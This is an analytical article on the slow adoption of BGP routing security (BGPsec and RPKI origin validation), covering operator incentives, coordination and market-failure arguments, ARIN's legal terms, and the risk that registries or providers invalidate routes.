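- **Security third:** the operator compares type and then length, and uses signatures only to break ties.

For each policy, they calculated an upper limit on H that holds regardless of which networks adopt. Under the second and third policies, adoption cannot protect some networks, because their operators always choose a forged route from a paying customer over a genuine one from a peer. The last column of the table comes from a simulated rollout to the 113 largest carriers, their stubs and 17 content providers, and leaves out attacks by stubs.

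| Policy | Operators who favoured it | Ceiling on H | Most that signing could add | Gain for content providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | 10% | about 100% | about 40 points | at least 26 points |
| Security second | 20% | 89% | 29 points | at least 9.4 points |
| Security third | 41% | 75% | 15 points | at least 4 points |

The operators' preferences come from a survey of 100 operators, 29% of whom gave no answer. The policy that would have made BGPsec effective was the least popular, understandably, because it can require an operator to use a route through a provider, which it pays, instead of a route through a customer, which would pay it.

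Most of the shortfall comes from downgrade attacks, in which a network that normally uses a signed route abandons it for a forged one. The web hosting company AS21740 had a signed route to its provider, the carrier Level 3. When the attacker claimed a direct connection to Level 3, AS21740 received a four-step forged route through a peer. It switched to that route under the second and third policies because peers, unlike providers, charge nothing. Lychev and colleagues proved that with security first, this cannot happen to a network whose signed route does not pass through the attacker.

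Downgrades also undermine the usual advice to start with the biggest carriers. Most networks reach these carriers through a paid connection, so almost any forged route to them looks cheaper. When all 13 top carriers and their stubs (about 20% of all networks) adopted, H for the adopters rose by less than 0.2 points under the two popular policies. Starting with the 13 largest carriers in the next tier worked better, but gained only about one point.

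Some networks became worse off when others adopted path signing. AS52142, a Polish provider that had not adopted it, originally chose a genuine route of three steps over a forged one of five. Its own provider then adopted path signing and switched to a longer, signed route. This lengthened AS52142's genuine route to six steps, so it chose the forged one. Such cases were rare, and more non-adopters gained than lost, because a provider that chose a better route also protected its customers. These losses cannot occur when every network ranks security third among its criteria for choosing routes.

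Operators that disagree about how to prioritize security can cause harm even without an attacker. In one example, a Norwegian network put security first while its Swedish provider put revenue first. After a link failed and recovered, their routes stayed in the backup arrangement instead of returning to normal. Routes always settle into a single stable state if all networks use the same policy, but no one can impose a policy on all of them.

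These figures come from a model, and they depend most on its assumptions about how operators value routes. The trends held when Lychev and colleagues added about 550,000 peer links that their map might have missed. But when the simulated operators preferred short peer routes to long customer routes, H without path signing rose to 71%, the most that signing could add under the third policy fell to 11 points, and the largest carriers were no longer especially exposed. The researchers tested this change only on the ceilings, not on the rollouts. They also counted every network equally, regardless of its traffic. A survey can establish only what operators expected to do.

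The assumption of universal origin validation was the furthest from reality. Few routes had ROAs at the time, so most hijackers had no need to forge a path. Deploying path signatures before origin checks would have protected against forged paths while leaving networks open to false origin claims, which were easier to make. The study appeared four years before the BGPsec standard, and it gave operators who read it little reason to budget for BGPsec in advance.

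### The smaller first step

The argument for separating the origin check is that a network can benefit from it by acting alone. Goldberg writes that a network can drop invalid routes even if nobody else on the path has upgraded, whereas BGPsec protects a route only once every network on it has. She calls BGPsec's requirement a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers have proposed ways for market forces to solve this problem, but operators never tried them with BGPsec. Origin validation also avoided most of the burdens described above because it doesn't require routers to do cryptography.

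The reply is that a determined attacker can still get past the smaller step. Goldberg shows that even if every network used RPKI, China Telecom could have intercepted a Verizon prefix by announcing the path "4134, 22394", although the two networks had no link. Defenders of the split can answer that such a forgery usually attracts less traffic than a hijack of a smaller address block. But less traffic may be enough for thieves who need to deceive only one certificate authority, as in the KlaySwap case.

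Origin validation eventually spread and BGPsec did not, which favours the split. But the comparison is uneven, because BGPsec builds on the RPKI and became a standard five years after it. Adoption was also slow even with the split. soBGP had offered cryptography outside the router and gradual deployment too, yet it failed, so being technically easy to adopt was evidently not enough. At most, the record supports the conclusion that the split made adoption possible. Based on the same evidence, *Rethinking Security For Internet Routing* recommends filters on customers' prefixes in most routers, combined with weaker cryptography than BGPsec's. ASPA, in which networks sign lists of their providers, is a current attempt to catch many forged paths without signing each announcement.

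Geoff Huston doubts that better engineering alone would have made the difference. In APNIC Labs' *Why is Securing BGP just so Damn Hard?* (first published in 2019), he gives ten reasons why the problem is inherently hard. Several concern the lack of any standard for judging whether routes are correct. Each network receives only the routes its neighbours select and pass on, so its view of the internet differs from every other network's. Business policies that make sense locally can combine to produce results nobody intended. Engineers can often recognise a bad route after it has done damage, but they can't specify what the correct routing table would be.

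Other reasons are economic. Huston compares security spending to a reverse lottery in which everyone buys a ticket and the winners are those who were not attacked. Because the winners never find out that they won, the spending is hard to justify. A network that pays for protection has higher costs than its competitors and little to advertise. He adds that partial adoption is a bigger problem in routing than on the web, because a browser can require a certificate from the one site it is visiting, while a router needs routes to every destination, signed or not. For decades, he writes, operators have relied on responding to incidents rather than preventing them.

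The later growth of ROAs shows that this pessimism was too broad for one part of the problem, verifying who holds a prefix. Huston's reasoning suggests that this part was easier because the registries had allocated the addresses and kept records against which claims could be checked. No comparable record existed of which networks connect to each other and on what terms, and many operators regard those terms as confidential. BGPsec avoided the need for such a record by having every network on the path sign the route, so it needed every network's cooperation.

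## Why did signing and checking wait for each other?

Origin validation needs much less cooperation than BGPsec, but *Are We There Yet?* (Gilad, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) still described its deployment as "frustratingly sluggish". Deployment was slow partly because signing and checking are each of little use without the other.

### A model of the two decisions

A simple model illustrates how this can halt adoption. Its numbers are invented, and it treats all holders as identical and all networks as identical. Let v be the share of networks that check routes and s the share of routes that holders have signed.

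- A holder expects to lose L to hijacks while nobody checks, and a ROA prevents the fraction v of that loss. Signing costs c. The holder signs if v·L > c.
- A network would gain H from checking if holders had signed every route, so at present it gains s·H. Checking costs k to set up and run. It also brings an expected loss e from dropping legitimate routes that have faulty records. The network checks if s·H > k + e.

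If L = 10, c = 2, H = 8, k = 2 and e = 2, all in thousands of dollars a year, signing pays once v exceeds 2/10 = 0.2, and checking pays once s exceeds (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5.

If no holder signs and no network checks, the first holder to sign ends up 2 worse off and the first network to check ends up 4 worse off. If they all do, a holder that withdrew its ROAs would save 2 but lose 10, and a network that stopped checking would save 4 but lose 8. Both situations are therefore stable. Full adoption leaves each holder 8 better off than no adoption and each network 4 better off, but no single holder or network can bring it about.

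Adoption can also stall partway. Suppose that 10% of networks check and holders have signed 30% of routes. Signing then brings in 1 but costs 2, and checking brings in 2.4 but costs 4, so nobody else joins. The table shows what would restart adoption, assuming existing adopters do not give up.

| Change | Signing pays if | Checking pays if | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | v > 0.2 | s > 0.5 | Adoption stalls |
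| c falls to 0.5 | v > 0.05 | s > 0.5 | Holders sign, then networks check |
| e falls to 0 | v > 0.2 | s > 0.25 | Networks check, then holders sign |
| Large networks raise v to 0.3 | v > 0.2 | s > 0.5 | Holders sign, then the other networks check |
| Large networks raise v to 0.3, but networks keep only half of H | v > 0.2 | never | Holders sign, but the other networks do not check |

Making signing cheaper can thus spread checking, even if checking costs as much as before. A few large networks can have the same effect, because v depends on which networks check as well as how many. A carrier that drops an invalid route also keeps it from the customers behind it, so a handful of carriers can protect a holder better than thousands of small networks. The order of events fits this account. According to Schulmann and colleagues, Cloudflare began checking in 2018 and Google and Amazon followed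 in 2021, before a notable worldwide increase in ROAs in 2022.

The last row of the table concerns who benefits from checking. Much of the value of a check at PCCW in 2008, for example, would have gone to YouTube and its users. If a network keeps only half of H, it checks only if 4s > 4, which is impossible because s cannot exceed 1. Full adoption is then no longer stable, even though each network's checking would still be worth 8 in total and cost only 4. In the resulting internet, nearly all holders sign and a minority of networks check. The gap between signing and checking that Schulmann and colleagues reported in 2024 looks somewhat like this, but it would look the same if checking were just a few years late.

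### The fear of dropping legitimate routes

*Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* identifies the fear of losing traffic through faulty ROAs as the main obstacle to checking. Networks earn money from the traffic they carry, so dropping an honest customer's route costs them revenue. The researchers estimated that about 79% of the invalid routes on a given day came from harmless conflicts, and they identified 52,846 such routes over six months. Besides mistakes in ROAs, the causes included several networks announcing the same block and operators moving routes to steer traffic.

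The 79% is a share of routes, not of traffic, and it depends on a machine-learning classifier's judgement of which conflicts are harmless. It is also weak evidence about the first networks to consider checking, which had few ROAs to check and so little to fear from faulty ones. The US standards agency NIST has found that the number of faulty ROAs grows in proportion to the number of prefixes covered. If the model's loss is e·s instead of a fixed e, a network checks if 8s > 2 + 2s, or once s exceeds one third. Fear of faulty ROAs better explains why checking continued to lag after ROAs had become common.

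The expected loss also depends on how many other networks check. When few do, a holder with a faulty ROA doesn't notice the fault. A network that drops the holder's route loses traffic that its competitors still carry, and its customers will probably blame it rather than the holder. Once the big carriers drop invalid routes, the same fault cuts the holder off from much of the internet, so the holder has to correct it. A network that starts checking at that stage risks losing little traffic. The Australian routing table of October 2025 contained very few invalid routes, perhaps partly because upstream networks had already removed others.

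The researchers expect faulty records to do more harm as checking spreads, and they cite a study in which the share of faulty ROAs stayed between 8% and 10%. This is compatible with the argument above, because each remaining fault cuts off more traffic as more networks drop the route, but each additional network that starts checking adds less to the damage.

They propose a daily list of harmless conflicts that networks can exempt from filtering. In tests, the classifier recognized 95% of harmless conflicts and nearly all hijacks. Such a list would directly reduce e and make checking worthwhile earlier. It would also remove the pressure on holders to correct their records, so networks might come to depend on the list permanently.

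### Who goes first?

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, analysed the problem without assuming that all users are alike. In their model, user i has a cost cᵢ and a benefit bᵢ(A) that depends on the set A of users who have adopted, and more adopters never reduce the benefit. For adoption to spread without compulsion, users must be able to join in some order u₁, u₂, …, uₙ such that

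bᵢ(Aᵢ) > cᵢ for every i,

where Aᵢ is the set of the first i adopters. If nobody is willing to go first, nobody adopts, even if a large group would gain by adopting together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

Differences between users matter because some holders signed very early. When RIPE NCC opened its hosted RPKI service in 2011, Deutsche Telekom created ROAs for its prefixes and many European networks soon followed, according to *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI*. The IETF did not publish the rules for checking until two years later. The illustrative model predicts no signing when v is close to zero, so either the hosted service had made signing almost effortless for these networks, or they signed for a reason other than immediate protection, such as expecting others to check later.

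Ozment and Schechter's model also leaves out expectations, since its users respond only to what others have already done. They contrast it with an earlier model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in which firms anticipate each other's choices. If the firms are alike and know each other's payoffs, they always adopt the better standard, and only incomplete information delays them. On this view, a carrier could speed up signing just by announcing a date when it will start dropping invalid routes, if holders believe it.

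Ozment and Schechter also identified a problem specific to protocols that prove who sent a message. The recipient of an unsigned message cannot tell whether it is forged or comes from an honest sender who has not adopted the protocol. Accepting all unsigned messages loses the main benefit of checking, and rejecting them cuts the recipient off from everyone who has not adopted. Rejecting them does the most harm at the beginning, when almost nobody signs, and this pushes the tipping point further away.

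They proposed that senders who adopt the protocol publish a secure notice of it in a signed version of the domain name system. Recipients could then reject unsigned messages that claim to come from those senders and still accept unsigned messages from others. In routing, a ROA is both the authorization and the notice, so RPKI avoids the worst of the problem. BGPsec has no equivalent notice. But even with RPKI, if a provider has signed a ROA for an address block and a customer using part of that block has signed nothing, recipients can't tell the customer's honest announcement from a forgery.

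Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a protocol past the tipping point: mandating it for everybody, mandating it for some, bundling it with something that early adopters want, making it useful inside a single organization, coordinating adoption by a group, and subsidizing it. Secure Shell, a protocol for controlling computers remotely, spread because an organization that used it on its own servers got nearly the full benefit at once. RPKI cannot spread this way, because an organization doesn't need a ROA to know which addresses are its own. Subsidies could lower c or k, and a mandate for large networks could raise v. Bundling is less predictable, as Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira note in *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services*.

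### Simulating a tipping point

Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, looked for a tipping point in adoption by running a simulation on a map of real networks. They measured a network's security as the probability that a single malicious network elsewhere could not divert a randomly chosen bit of the traffic passing through it. In each round, a network adopted if doing so would raise this probability by more than a fixed amount, which represented the cost of adopting.

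When the 25 best-connected networks were the first to adopt Secure BGP, every network eventually adopted it if the cost was below 0.023, and hardly any did if the cost was above that. Every version of the simulation had the same kind of abrupt change. Each adoption raises the benefit for others, so adoption either keeps spreading or stops. Adoption also succeeded at much higher costs when it started with the biggest networks than when it started with US government or university networks, even when there were ten times as many of the latter.

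In practice, the number of ROAs grew gradually. This doesn't refute the simulation, because its rounds don't correspond to any length of calendar time. But Chan and colleagues gave every network the same cost per unit of traffic, which probably made the simulated jump sharper than it would be if costs varied.

Chan and colleagues' ranking of designs fits the later record less well. In their simulation, networks would adopt origin checks alone only at a lower cost than any other design tested. If an attacker could read only the messages sent to it, networks would adopt path signing at about ten times that cost. Yet networks later adopted origin checks and not BGPsec, which signs the whole path. The ranking covers only benefits, so the reason may be that origin checks cost less than a tenth as much. Or carriers may care less about security than the simulation assumed. Chan and colleagues supposed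 that a network values the protection of all traffic passing through it because safer carriage attracts customers. They acknowledged that their cost thresholds do not translate into dollars.

They also suggested deploying protocols in stages, each of which is worth deploying on its own. The split between origin validation and path validation follows this principle, except that the first stage was not worth deploying until enough other networks had joined.

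### Could competition for traffic drive adoption?

Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, assumed that providers do not care about security at all. In their plan for path signing, a provider adopts it to attract traffic for which its customers pay. The plan has three parts:

- Networks that have adopted path signing prefer a fully signed path when two routes are otherwise equally good.
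- Providers equip their stub customers to sign without checking.
- Governments or industry groups pay or require a few well-connected networks to start.

In one contest from the simulation, the carrier Sprint, an early adopter, could reach the stub network AS18608 through either AS8359 or AS13789. The routes were equally good, so Sprint chose AS8359 by a tie-break unrelated to security. AS13789 then adopted path signing and upgraded the stub, which made its route the only fully signed one, and Sprint switched to it. Three rounds later, AS8359 had lost enough traffic in this way that it adopted path signing too. The simulation contained more than 6,500 such contests involving its early adopters.

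The main simulation covered about 36,000 networks and began with ten early adopters: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai, Limelight and five large carriers. A provider adopted path signing if it expected its customer traffic to rise by more than a threshold θ, which represents the cost of deployment. With θ at 5%, 85% of networks ended up with path signing and 65% of paths were fully signed.

For most providers the advantage was temporary. AS8359's traffic rose to more than 125% of its starting level and then fell back as others caught up. At the end only 8% of providers had over 5% more traffic than at the start, but those that never adopted had lost 13% of theirs on average. Providers were competing for a fixed amount of traffic, so many adopted only to recover what they had lost. About 20% of providers never adopted because no competitor could take their customers' traffic.

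Higher costs reduced adoption. With θ at 50%, even 200 large early adopters brought in only 53% of networks, and 96% of the secured networks were stubs upgraded by their providers. In a second version of the model, which counted traffic received from customers, some providers gained by turning off path signing. At least 10% of providers could gain this way for one or more destinations.

Randy Bush, who later wrote the IETF's advice on using origin validation, attacked the study on the NANOG mailing list as "voodoo economics". He argued that carrying traffic between providers often costs more than it earns, so carriers usually try to shed traffic instead of attracting it. He thought security itself would motivate deployment, and that the biggest obstacle was the power RPKI gave the regional registries over operators' routing. He also doubted the simulation's assumption that carriers prefer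 routes through customers.

In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, a reply written with Schapira, Goldberg (2011) argued that customers commonly pay by volume, that the plan requires only that most providers earn some of their revenue this way, and that other motives, including security, would speed up adoption further. Patrick Gilmore (2011), another participant, disputed Bush's last point. For a small number of customers, he had checked routes on well over half of the largest carriers and found that those carriers preferred customer routes.

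Nobody carried out the plan, so later events did not settle the argument. Gill and colleagues wrote that the model could not predict deployment. Even if the plan had succeeded, it might not have made routing much safer. In later simulations by Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, path signing added relatively little protection when networks used it only to break ties.

More importantly, the mechanism does not work for origin validation. It depends on networks choosing signed routes over equally good unsigned ones, but a ROA applies to every route to its prefix. A provider cannot win traffic from a competitor by persuading a customer to sign, because signing makes the customer's routes through both providers valid. A provider that checks routes can even lose traffic to a competitor by dropping a faulty but honest route. Origin validation, the part of the system that operators eventually deployed,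 therefore lacked the market pressure that Gill and colleagues simulated.

### Is secured routing a market failure?

Geoff Huston argued in APNIC's *Is secured routing a market failure?* (2022) that secure routing is a market failure. Customers cannot see routing security, so a provider cannot charge more for it. Applications would benefit from it, but they already use TLS, which encrypts connections and verifies the server's identity. They would need TLS even if routing were secure, because somebody on the correct path could otherwise read or alter their traffic. Application owners therefore have no reason to pay networks for secure routes. The first operator to adopt also has to pay from the start, although the full benefit arrives only when every operator has adopted.

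Huston compares secure routing to a public good, for which the usual remedy is regulation. If a rule applied to every network, none could enjoy the benefits without sharing the cost. But he opposed such a rule because he considered the technology immature and because a national rule would burden domestic networks without stopping false routes from abroad.

Huston's point about the last operator is true of BGPsec but not of origin validation. He dismissed origin checks as so easy to evade that they hardly count as security. That seems too harsh, because an attacker who evades them usually captures less traffic.

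The argument about TLS also weakens Huston's conclusion. A market fails when people go without something worth more than it costs. If TLS already prevents most of the harm, secure routing may be worth little, and slow adoption may be a sensible response to low demand. Huston comes close to this view when he writes that no application is waiting for secured routing.

But TLS does not prevent all the harm from false routes. The KlaySwap attackers got around it, and it cannot restore traffic that a false route sends nowhere, as in the YouTube outage. The losses from the two cryptocurrency thefts were probably small compared with the cost of deployment across tens of thousands of networks, so the case for a market failure rests mainly on the cost of the outages that better checking would prevent.

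Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whom Ozment and Schechter cite, argued that network effects are common but seldom cause market failure, because property rights, private deals or government action usually correct them. Routing partly supports this argument, since a few carriers can protect much of the internet and several began dropping invalid routes though no law required it. But they began well after the IETF had published the standards.

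### Coordination, externality or ignorance?

Low adoption can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different remedy. The first is a coordination failure, in which every party would gain from adopting once enough others had, so a temporary push is sufficient. The second is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on third parties. *Information Security Economics* gives the example of Lojack, a system for tracking stolen cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft plummeted because stealing cars had become too dangerous, which also helped owners who had paid nothing. When most of the benefit goes to others, a temporary push fails because the parties stop when it ends. Third, an organization may not have heard of the system or may never have considered its costs and benefits.

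In the 2018 survey, network operators' main reason for not adopting RPKI was that few others used it, which suggests a coordination problem in the early years. But operators who answer a questionnaire about hijacking are more likely than most to know about RPKI, so the survey probably missed many organizations that had not heard of it.

By 2024, a lack of networks checking routes could no longer explain most of the missing ROAs. Testart and colleagues report that almost all of the largest carriers were dropping invalid routes. During a leak in August 2023, most of the invalid routes reached fewer than 15% of the collectors run by RouteViews, a public routing monitor. Signing therefore offered protection, yet about half of IPv4 prefixes still had no ROA.

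The regional differences support the same conclusion. Coverage of IPv4 prefixes was 73% in the RIPE NCC region, 47% in Latin America, 37% in the Asia-Pacific region, 32% in North America and 28% in Africa. Holders everywhere benefit from the same large carriers' checks, so v cannot differ enough to explain the gap between Europe and North America. Costs or awareness must account for most of it.

Lack of awareness and lack of incentive are harder to separate. *Why is Routing Security Adoption Moving So Slowly?* (Wolff, 2024) reports that education and government networks have both less awareness of RPKI and fewer incentives to adopt it. That study, written with Testart and others, used public routing data, in which a prefix looks the same whether its holder has never heard of RPKI or has decided against it. It also found that most networks have signed either nearly all of their address space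 or nearly none. Ignorance would produce this pattern, but so would difficulty getting started.

Small networks find the extra work harder, according to Testart and colleagues, but small size alone does not prevent signing. In the Asia-Pacific region, more than 60% of networks had signed over a fifth of their address space. These networks held about 40% of the region's addresses, so they were smaller than average. In North America, fewer than a quarter of networks had signed that much.

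Externalities should matter more for checking than for signing, because a network that signs protects its own addresses, while a network that checks also protects others. But they do not seem to have been decisive, since the largest carriers, whose checks help others most, are well ahead of other networks. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* cites a January 2024 count in which 33% of 413 major operators checked routes, and a 2023 study that found full checking at only 12.3% of all networks. These counts used different methods, but both are far below the rate among the largest carriers.

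One explanation is that a large carrier has more customers of its own to protect and so keeps more of H. Ozment and Schechter mention a similar finding that larger banks adopted cash machines sooner than smaller ones. A small network whose providers already check gains little by checking too, because few invalid routes reach it. If it doesn't check, it may be free-riding, or it may have reasonably decided not to duplicate its providers' work.

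The strongest evidence against ignorance as a general explanation comes from North America, where holders had ROAs for 76% of IPv6 prefixes but only 32% of IPv4 prefixes. An organization that has signed its IPv6 addresses evidently knows about RPKI. Networks that use IPv6 may be more technically capable, which would account for some of the difference. But many IPv4 blocks are older than the registries, and their holders usually have to complete legal steps before they can sign.

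## How did contracts and registry power slow adoption?

Anyone who wants to sign or check routes has to deal with a registry first, and in North America this meant accepting contracts that many organizations disliked. A validator needs a small file from each registry, called a trust anchor locator, to verify that registry's root certificate. Four of the five registries let software makers ship this file with their validators. The American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN), which serves the United States, Canada and part of the Caribbean, instead made each network download the file from its website and accept a Relying Party Agreement.

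### ARIN's terms

*Lowering Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (Yoo and Wishnick, 2019) reports a year-long study of operators' widespread belief that legal problems were slowing RPKI adoption in North America. Yoo and Wishnick interviewed engineers, lawyers and others involved, and analysed the registries' agreements.

Much of the trouble came from an indemnity clause. A network that relied on ARIN's data had to pay ARIN's legal costs and any damages if one of the network's customers sued ARIN over faulty data it had published, even if ARIN had been negligent. No other registry clearly imposed such a duty. RIPE NCC, for example, disclaimed liability but did not ask networks to cover its losses.

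The clause caused delay more often than refusal. Many companies require a legal review of any contract that contains an indemnity, so an engineer who wanted to try route checking first had to persuade the legal department to do one. US federal agencies could not lawfully accept an open-ended indemnity. ARIN was willing to waive it for them, but Yoo and Wishnick thought ARIN should publicize the waiver more widely. ARIN's own members had already accepted a similar indemnity in their membership contracts, which suggests the clause was seldom decisive by itself.

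A second clause prohibited networks from passing on ARIN's data in machine-readable form. A router manufacturer, for instance, could not give customers a ready-made list of validated records.

Yoo and Wishnick cite a December 2018 count in which 20% of the networks that checked routes left out ARIN's data. Those networks treated every prefix signed through ARIN as unsigned, so a ROA protected North American holders less than European ones. Job Snijders, who later wrote the current ROA standard, objected on the NANOG mailing list. In *Report on Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption*, he called it unreasonable to make Dutch, Indian, Russian and Chinese networks sign a contract with ARIN to protect ARIN's members.

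ARIN had reason to be cautious, because a lawsuit after an outage could threaten the organization that keeps the region's address records. Yoo and Wishnick found no US court case over faulty data from comparable systems, such as the certificates that secure websites. But they could not rule out a negligence claim, and even a baseless one would be expensive to defend against. They therefore thought ARIN could reasonably drop the agreement or keep it as a disclaimer of liability. They objected to the indemnity, arguing that ARIN is best placed to prevent its own mistakes and has less reason to do so if others pay for them. They also suggested moving the RPKI repository to a separate company, which could accept more legal risk because it would have no other functions to protect.

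### Addresses older than the registry

Many American universities, companies and agencies received their addresses before ARIN existed and had used them for years without a contract or fees. To sign ROAs for this "legacy" space, they had to accept ARIN's registration agreement, in which they acknowledged that they had no property rights in the addresses. Some believed they owned the addresses and preferred to go without RPKI.

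Yoo and Wishnick recommended a separate contract for RPKI that left the property question open. RIPE NCC and APNIC already offered ways to use RPKI without full membership. But Yoo and Wishnick doubted that the legacy agreement was decisive, because most operators that had signed it still had not deployed RPKI.

ARIN changed most of the disputed terms over the next four years. Curran (2019) announced in *ARIN Announces New Relying Party Agreement (RPA) To Spur Use of RPKI* that the indemnity would no longer cover possible misconduct by ARIN and that researchers could share its data in machine-readable form. In September 2022, ARIN dropped the clause on property rights. That month, Gorman (2022) announced in *Change to Management of the Trust Anchor Locator (TAL)* that nobody needed to sign an agreement to redistribute ARIN's data for routing. Three days later, Curran (2022) published a further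 revision clarifying that software makers could distribute the trust anchor file.

The revision did not settle the matter immediately. NLnet Labs, which makes the validator Routinator, had prepared a release that included ARIN's file. According to *ARIN RPA updated (again) to address TAL distribution* (Band, 2022), NLnet Labs paused the release after Yoo pointed out that another section still seemed to require every recipient to accept the agreement's main terms. Yoo also considered the indemnity only partly fixed, because the revision excluded ARIN's gross negligence but apparently not its ordinary negligence.

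### How much do the contracts explain?

The contracts may account for some of North America's lag behind Europe in IPv4 coverage, but legal terms alone do not explain coverage in the other regions. The African registry, AFRINIC, required no agreement from networks that checked routes, yet its region had the lowest coverage in 2024. RIPE NCC did attach terms to its data, and its region had the highest coverage.

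Comparing IPv6 with IPv4 helps separate the effects of the two contracts. In IPv6, ROAs covered a larger share of prefixes in ARIN's region than even in RIPE NCC's, where they covered 69%. The agreement for checkers applied to both IPv4 and IPv6, so it cannot explain why North America lagged only in IPv4. Legacy space can explain this, because it consists of IPv4 addresses. However, Testart and colleagues warn that prefix counts are a poor measure of IPv6 adoption.

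Contracts also do not explain the differences within ARIN's region. Testart and Wolff (2025) report in *The Role of RIRs in RPKI Adoption* that ROAs covered 73% of the IPv6 space held by ARIN's largest networks but only 29% of the space held by its smallest. A White House roadmap on routing security, cited by Schulmann and colleagues, lists administrative barriers alongside lack of understanding and low priority.

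### What engineers needed from the registries

Testart and Wolff interviewed engineers who had worked on RPKI in their own organizations. There were 13 engineers according to the abstract, but 11, from eight organizations, according to the methods section. Most worked in North America, and the researchers found them through industry events and personal recommendations. The interviews therefore show what slowed organizations that had decided to act on RPKI, but provide less evidence about those that never considered it.

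Organizations responded differently to ARIN's legacy agreement. One engineer's organization had been negotiating with ARIN for at least a year and was not signing ROAs in the meantime. At another organization, the lawyers accepted the terms because it already had contracts with ARIN. ARIN publicly reported that 12,382 organizations with legacy address space still had no agreement. Some did not know that they could negotiate the terms.

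Other obstacles were clerical. Some organizations could not log in to their ARIN accounts because the authorized employee had left, and recovering access required money and paperwork. One participant said that at a public institution, "if it's a dollar that becomes a problem". ARIN's early signing system was also laborious. A holder had to generate a key pair, upload the public key and sign each request, so that the holder could not later deny having made the ROA. The participant who described this procedure attributed it to ARIN's fear of liability.

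Participants praised the registries' improved signing portals and RIPE NCC's tools, which show the history of a ROA and how widely networks see a route. ARIN also offered legacy holders a $200 fee, however many addresses they held, if they signed an agreement before the end of 2023. One participant ran a campaign to tell smaller networks about the deadline, and estimated that the networks contacted signed agreements at 20 times the rate ARIN saw among legacy holders generally. This suggests that lack of awareness limited the discount's effect, although the networks contacted may also have been more receptive than most.

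Needs varied with the type of organization:

- **Large providers** held addresses from several registries, each with its own software interface, so they built their own tools. They also needed complete lists of their addresses, because different departments had often received blocks independently.
- **Small networks** often had nobody to maintain such tools. One issued ROAs without consulting its regional provider and broke its protection against attack traffic, because the new ROAs led to the deletion of a record in another database on which the protection relied.
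- **Schools, hospitals and utilities** may hold addresses without employing routing specialists, and seldom attend the conferences where operators learn about RPKI. Testart and Wolff suggest reaching them through their own industry groups and their internet providers.

### Leased and reassigned addresses

A company that leases addresses, or uses part of its provider's block, usually cannot sign for them because the registry recognizes only the direct holder. At ARIN, a customer that receives part of a provider's block can publish an entry for it in the older routing database but cannot create a ROA. RPKI's design allows a holder that runs its own signing service to issue the customer a certificate, which lets the customer sign. But nearly all of ARIN's RPKI users rely on its hosted service instead, according to BTW Media, a news outlet that covers the registries critically.

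The address holder has to create the ROA, but a hijack mainly hurts the customer that uses the addresses. In the KlaySwap theft, Dreamline held the addresses and Kakao used them. A lessee still depends on the holder after the first ROA, because the holder must authorize the new AS number before the lessee moves to a new network. Otherwise, the old ROA will make the lessee's route invalid.

Signing for a large address block is difficult for the holder too, who must first find out which parts customers announce. Several of Testart and Wolff's participants struggled with old allocations and poor records. One rebuilt the list of their organization's holdings every day from the registries' published files and routing tables.

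### The power to make a route invalid

Some operators objected to RPKI itself because it gives registries, and the courts and governments above them, influence over which routes other networks accept. In *Routing Insecurity*, Dobbins (2015) feared that authorities would interfere with BGP as they had with domain names, and wondered whether the existing system was preferable despite its errors.

In *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (2013), Cooper, Heilman and colleagues worked out what such interference could look like. Few ROAs existed at the time, so they modelled a fully deployed RPKI from routing data and registry records. In the model, ARIN certifies the carrier Sprint for 63.160.0.0/12, and Sprint certifies a smaller company, Continental Broadband, for 63.174.16.0/20. Continental has signed five ROAs, one of which authorizes AS17054 to announce the whole /20.

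Sprint can disable only Continental's ROA for the /20 by replacing Continental's certificate with one that omits 63.174.24.0/24. Validators then discard that ROA because it claims addresses the certificate no longer contains. The other four ROAs remain in force because none of them includes those 256 addresses. Revoking the certificate would make all five fail, and the resulting outcry might deter Sprint.

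The effect on Continental's route depends on whether another ROA covers it. Cooper and colleagues consider a ROA that lets Sprint's AS1239 announce the /12, with a maximum length of 13.

| Sprint's action | Continental's ROAs lost | Route to the /20 if Sprint has no ROA for the /12 | Route to the /20 if Sprint has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | valid | valid |
| Revokes the certificate | 5 | not found | invalid |
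| Replaces it, omitting one /24 | 1 | not found | invalid |

In the last column, networks that drop invalid routes stop using Continental's route. Sprint can cause this without Continental's consent, and replacing a certificate adds no entry to the public list of revoked certificates. ARIN could do the same from one level higher, but it would have to reissue some of the certificates and ROAs below Sprint, which would be easier to notice. An intruder who controlled the right account could also misuse this power, and whoever acted as root for AI agents would have a similar power.

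Registries can also use this power across borders. Cooper and colleagues found that ARIN, because it certified Sprint, could invalidate ROAs for networks in Europe and the Middle East, although it is accountable only to members in its own region. They compared a registry or carrier to a landlord who can evict a tenant without going to court.

Public monitoring gives limited protection against abuse. Anyone can download the repositories and compare them from day to day, and Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, in *From the Consent of the Routed*, built tools that detect and display changes. But organizations often replace certificates for ordinary reasons, so an abusive change is hard to recognize, and recognizing it does not restore the route.

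Operators can also override the result, because each network decides what its routers do with invalid routes. Accepting an invalid route protects a network from a registry's decision only if the route still reaches it, and Cooper and colleagues note that the route won't arrive if all the network's neighbours drop it. An operator that accepts all invalid routes also gives up protection against hijacks of smaller address blocks.

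Removing a ROA usually leaves the route "not found", and networks accept such routes. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) also notes that an expired ROA normally does little harm, but that the route can become invalid if a second ROA covers the same addresses. This exception matters more as adoption grows, because each provider that signs a ROA for a large block protects it against hijackers but also makes customers inside it depend on their own ROAs staying in force.

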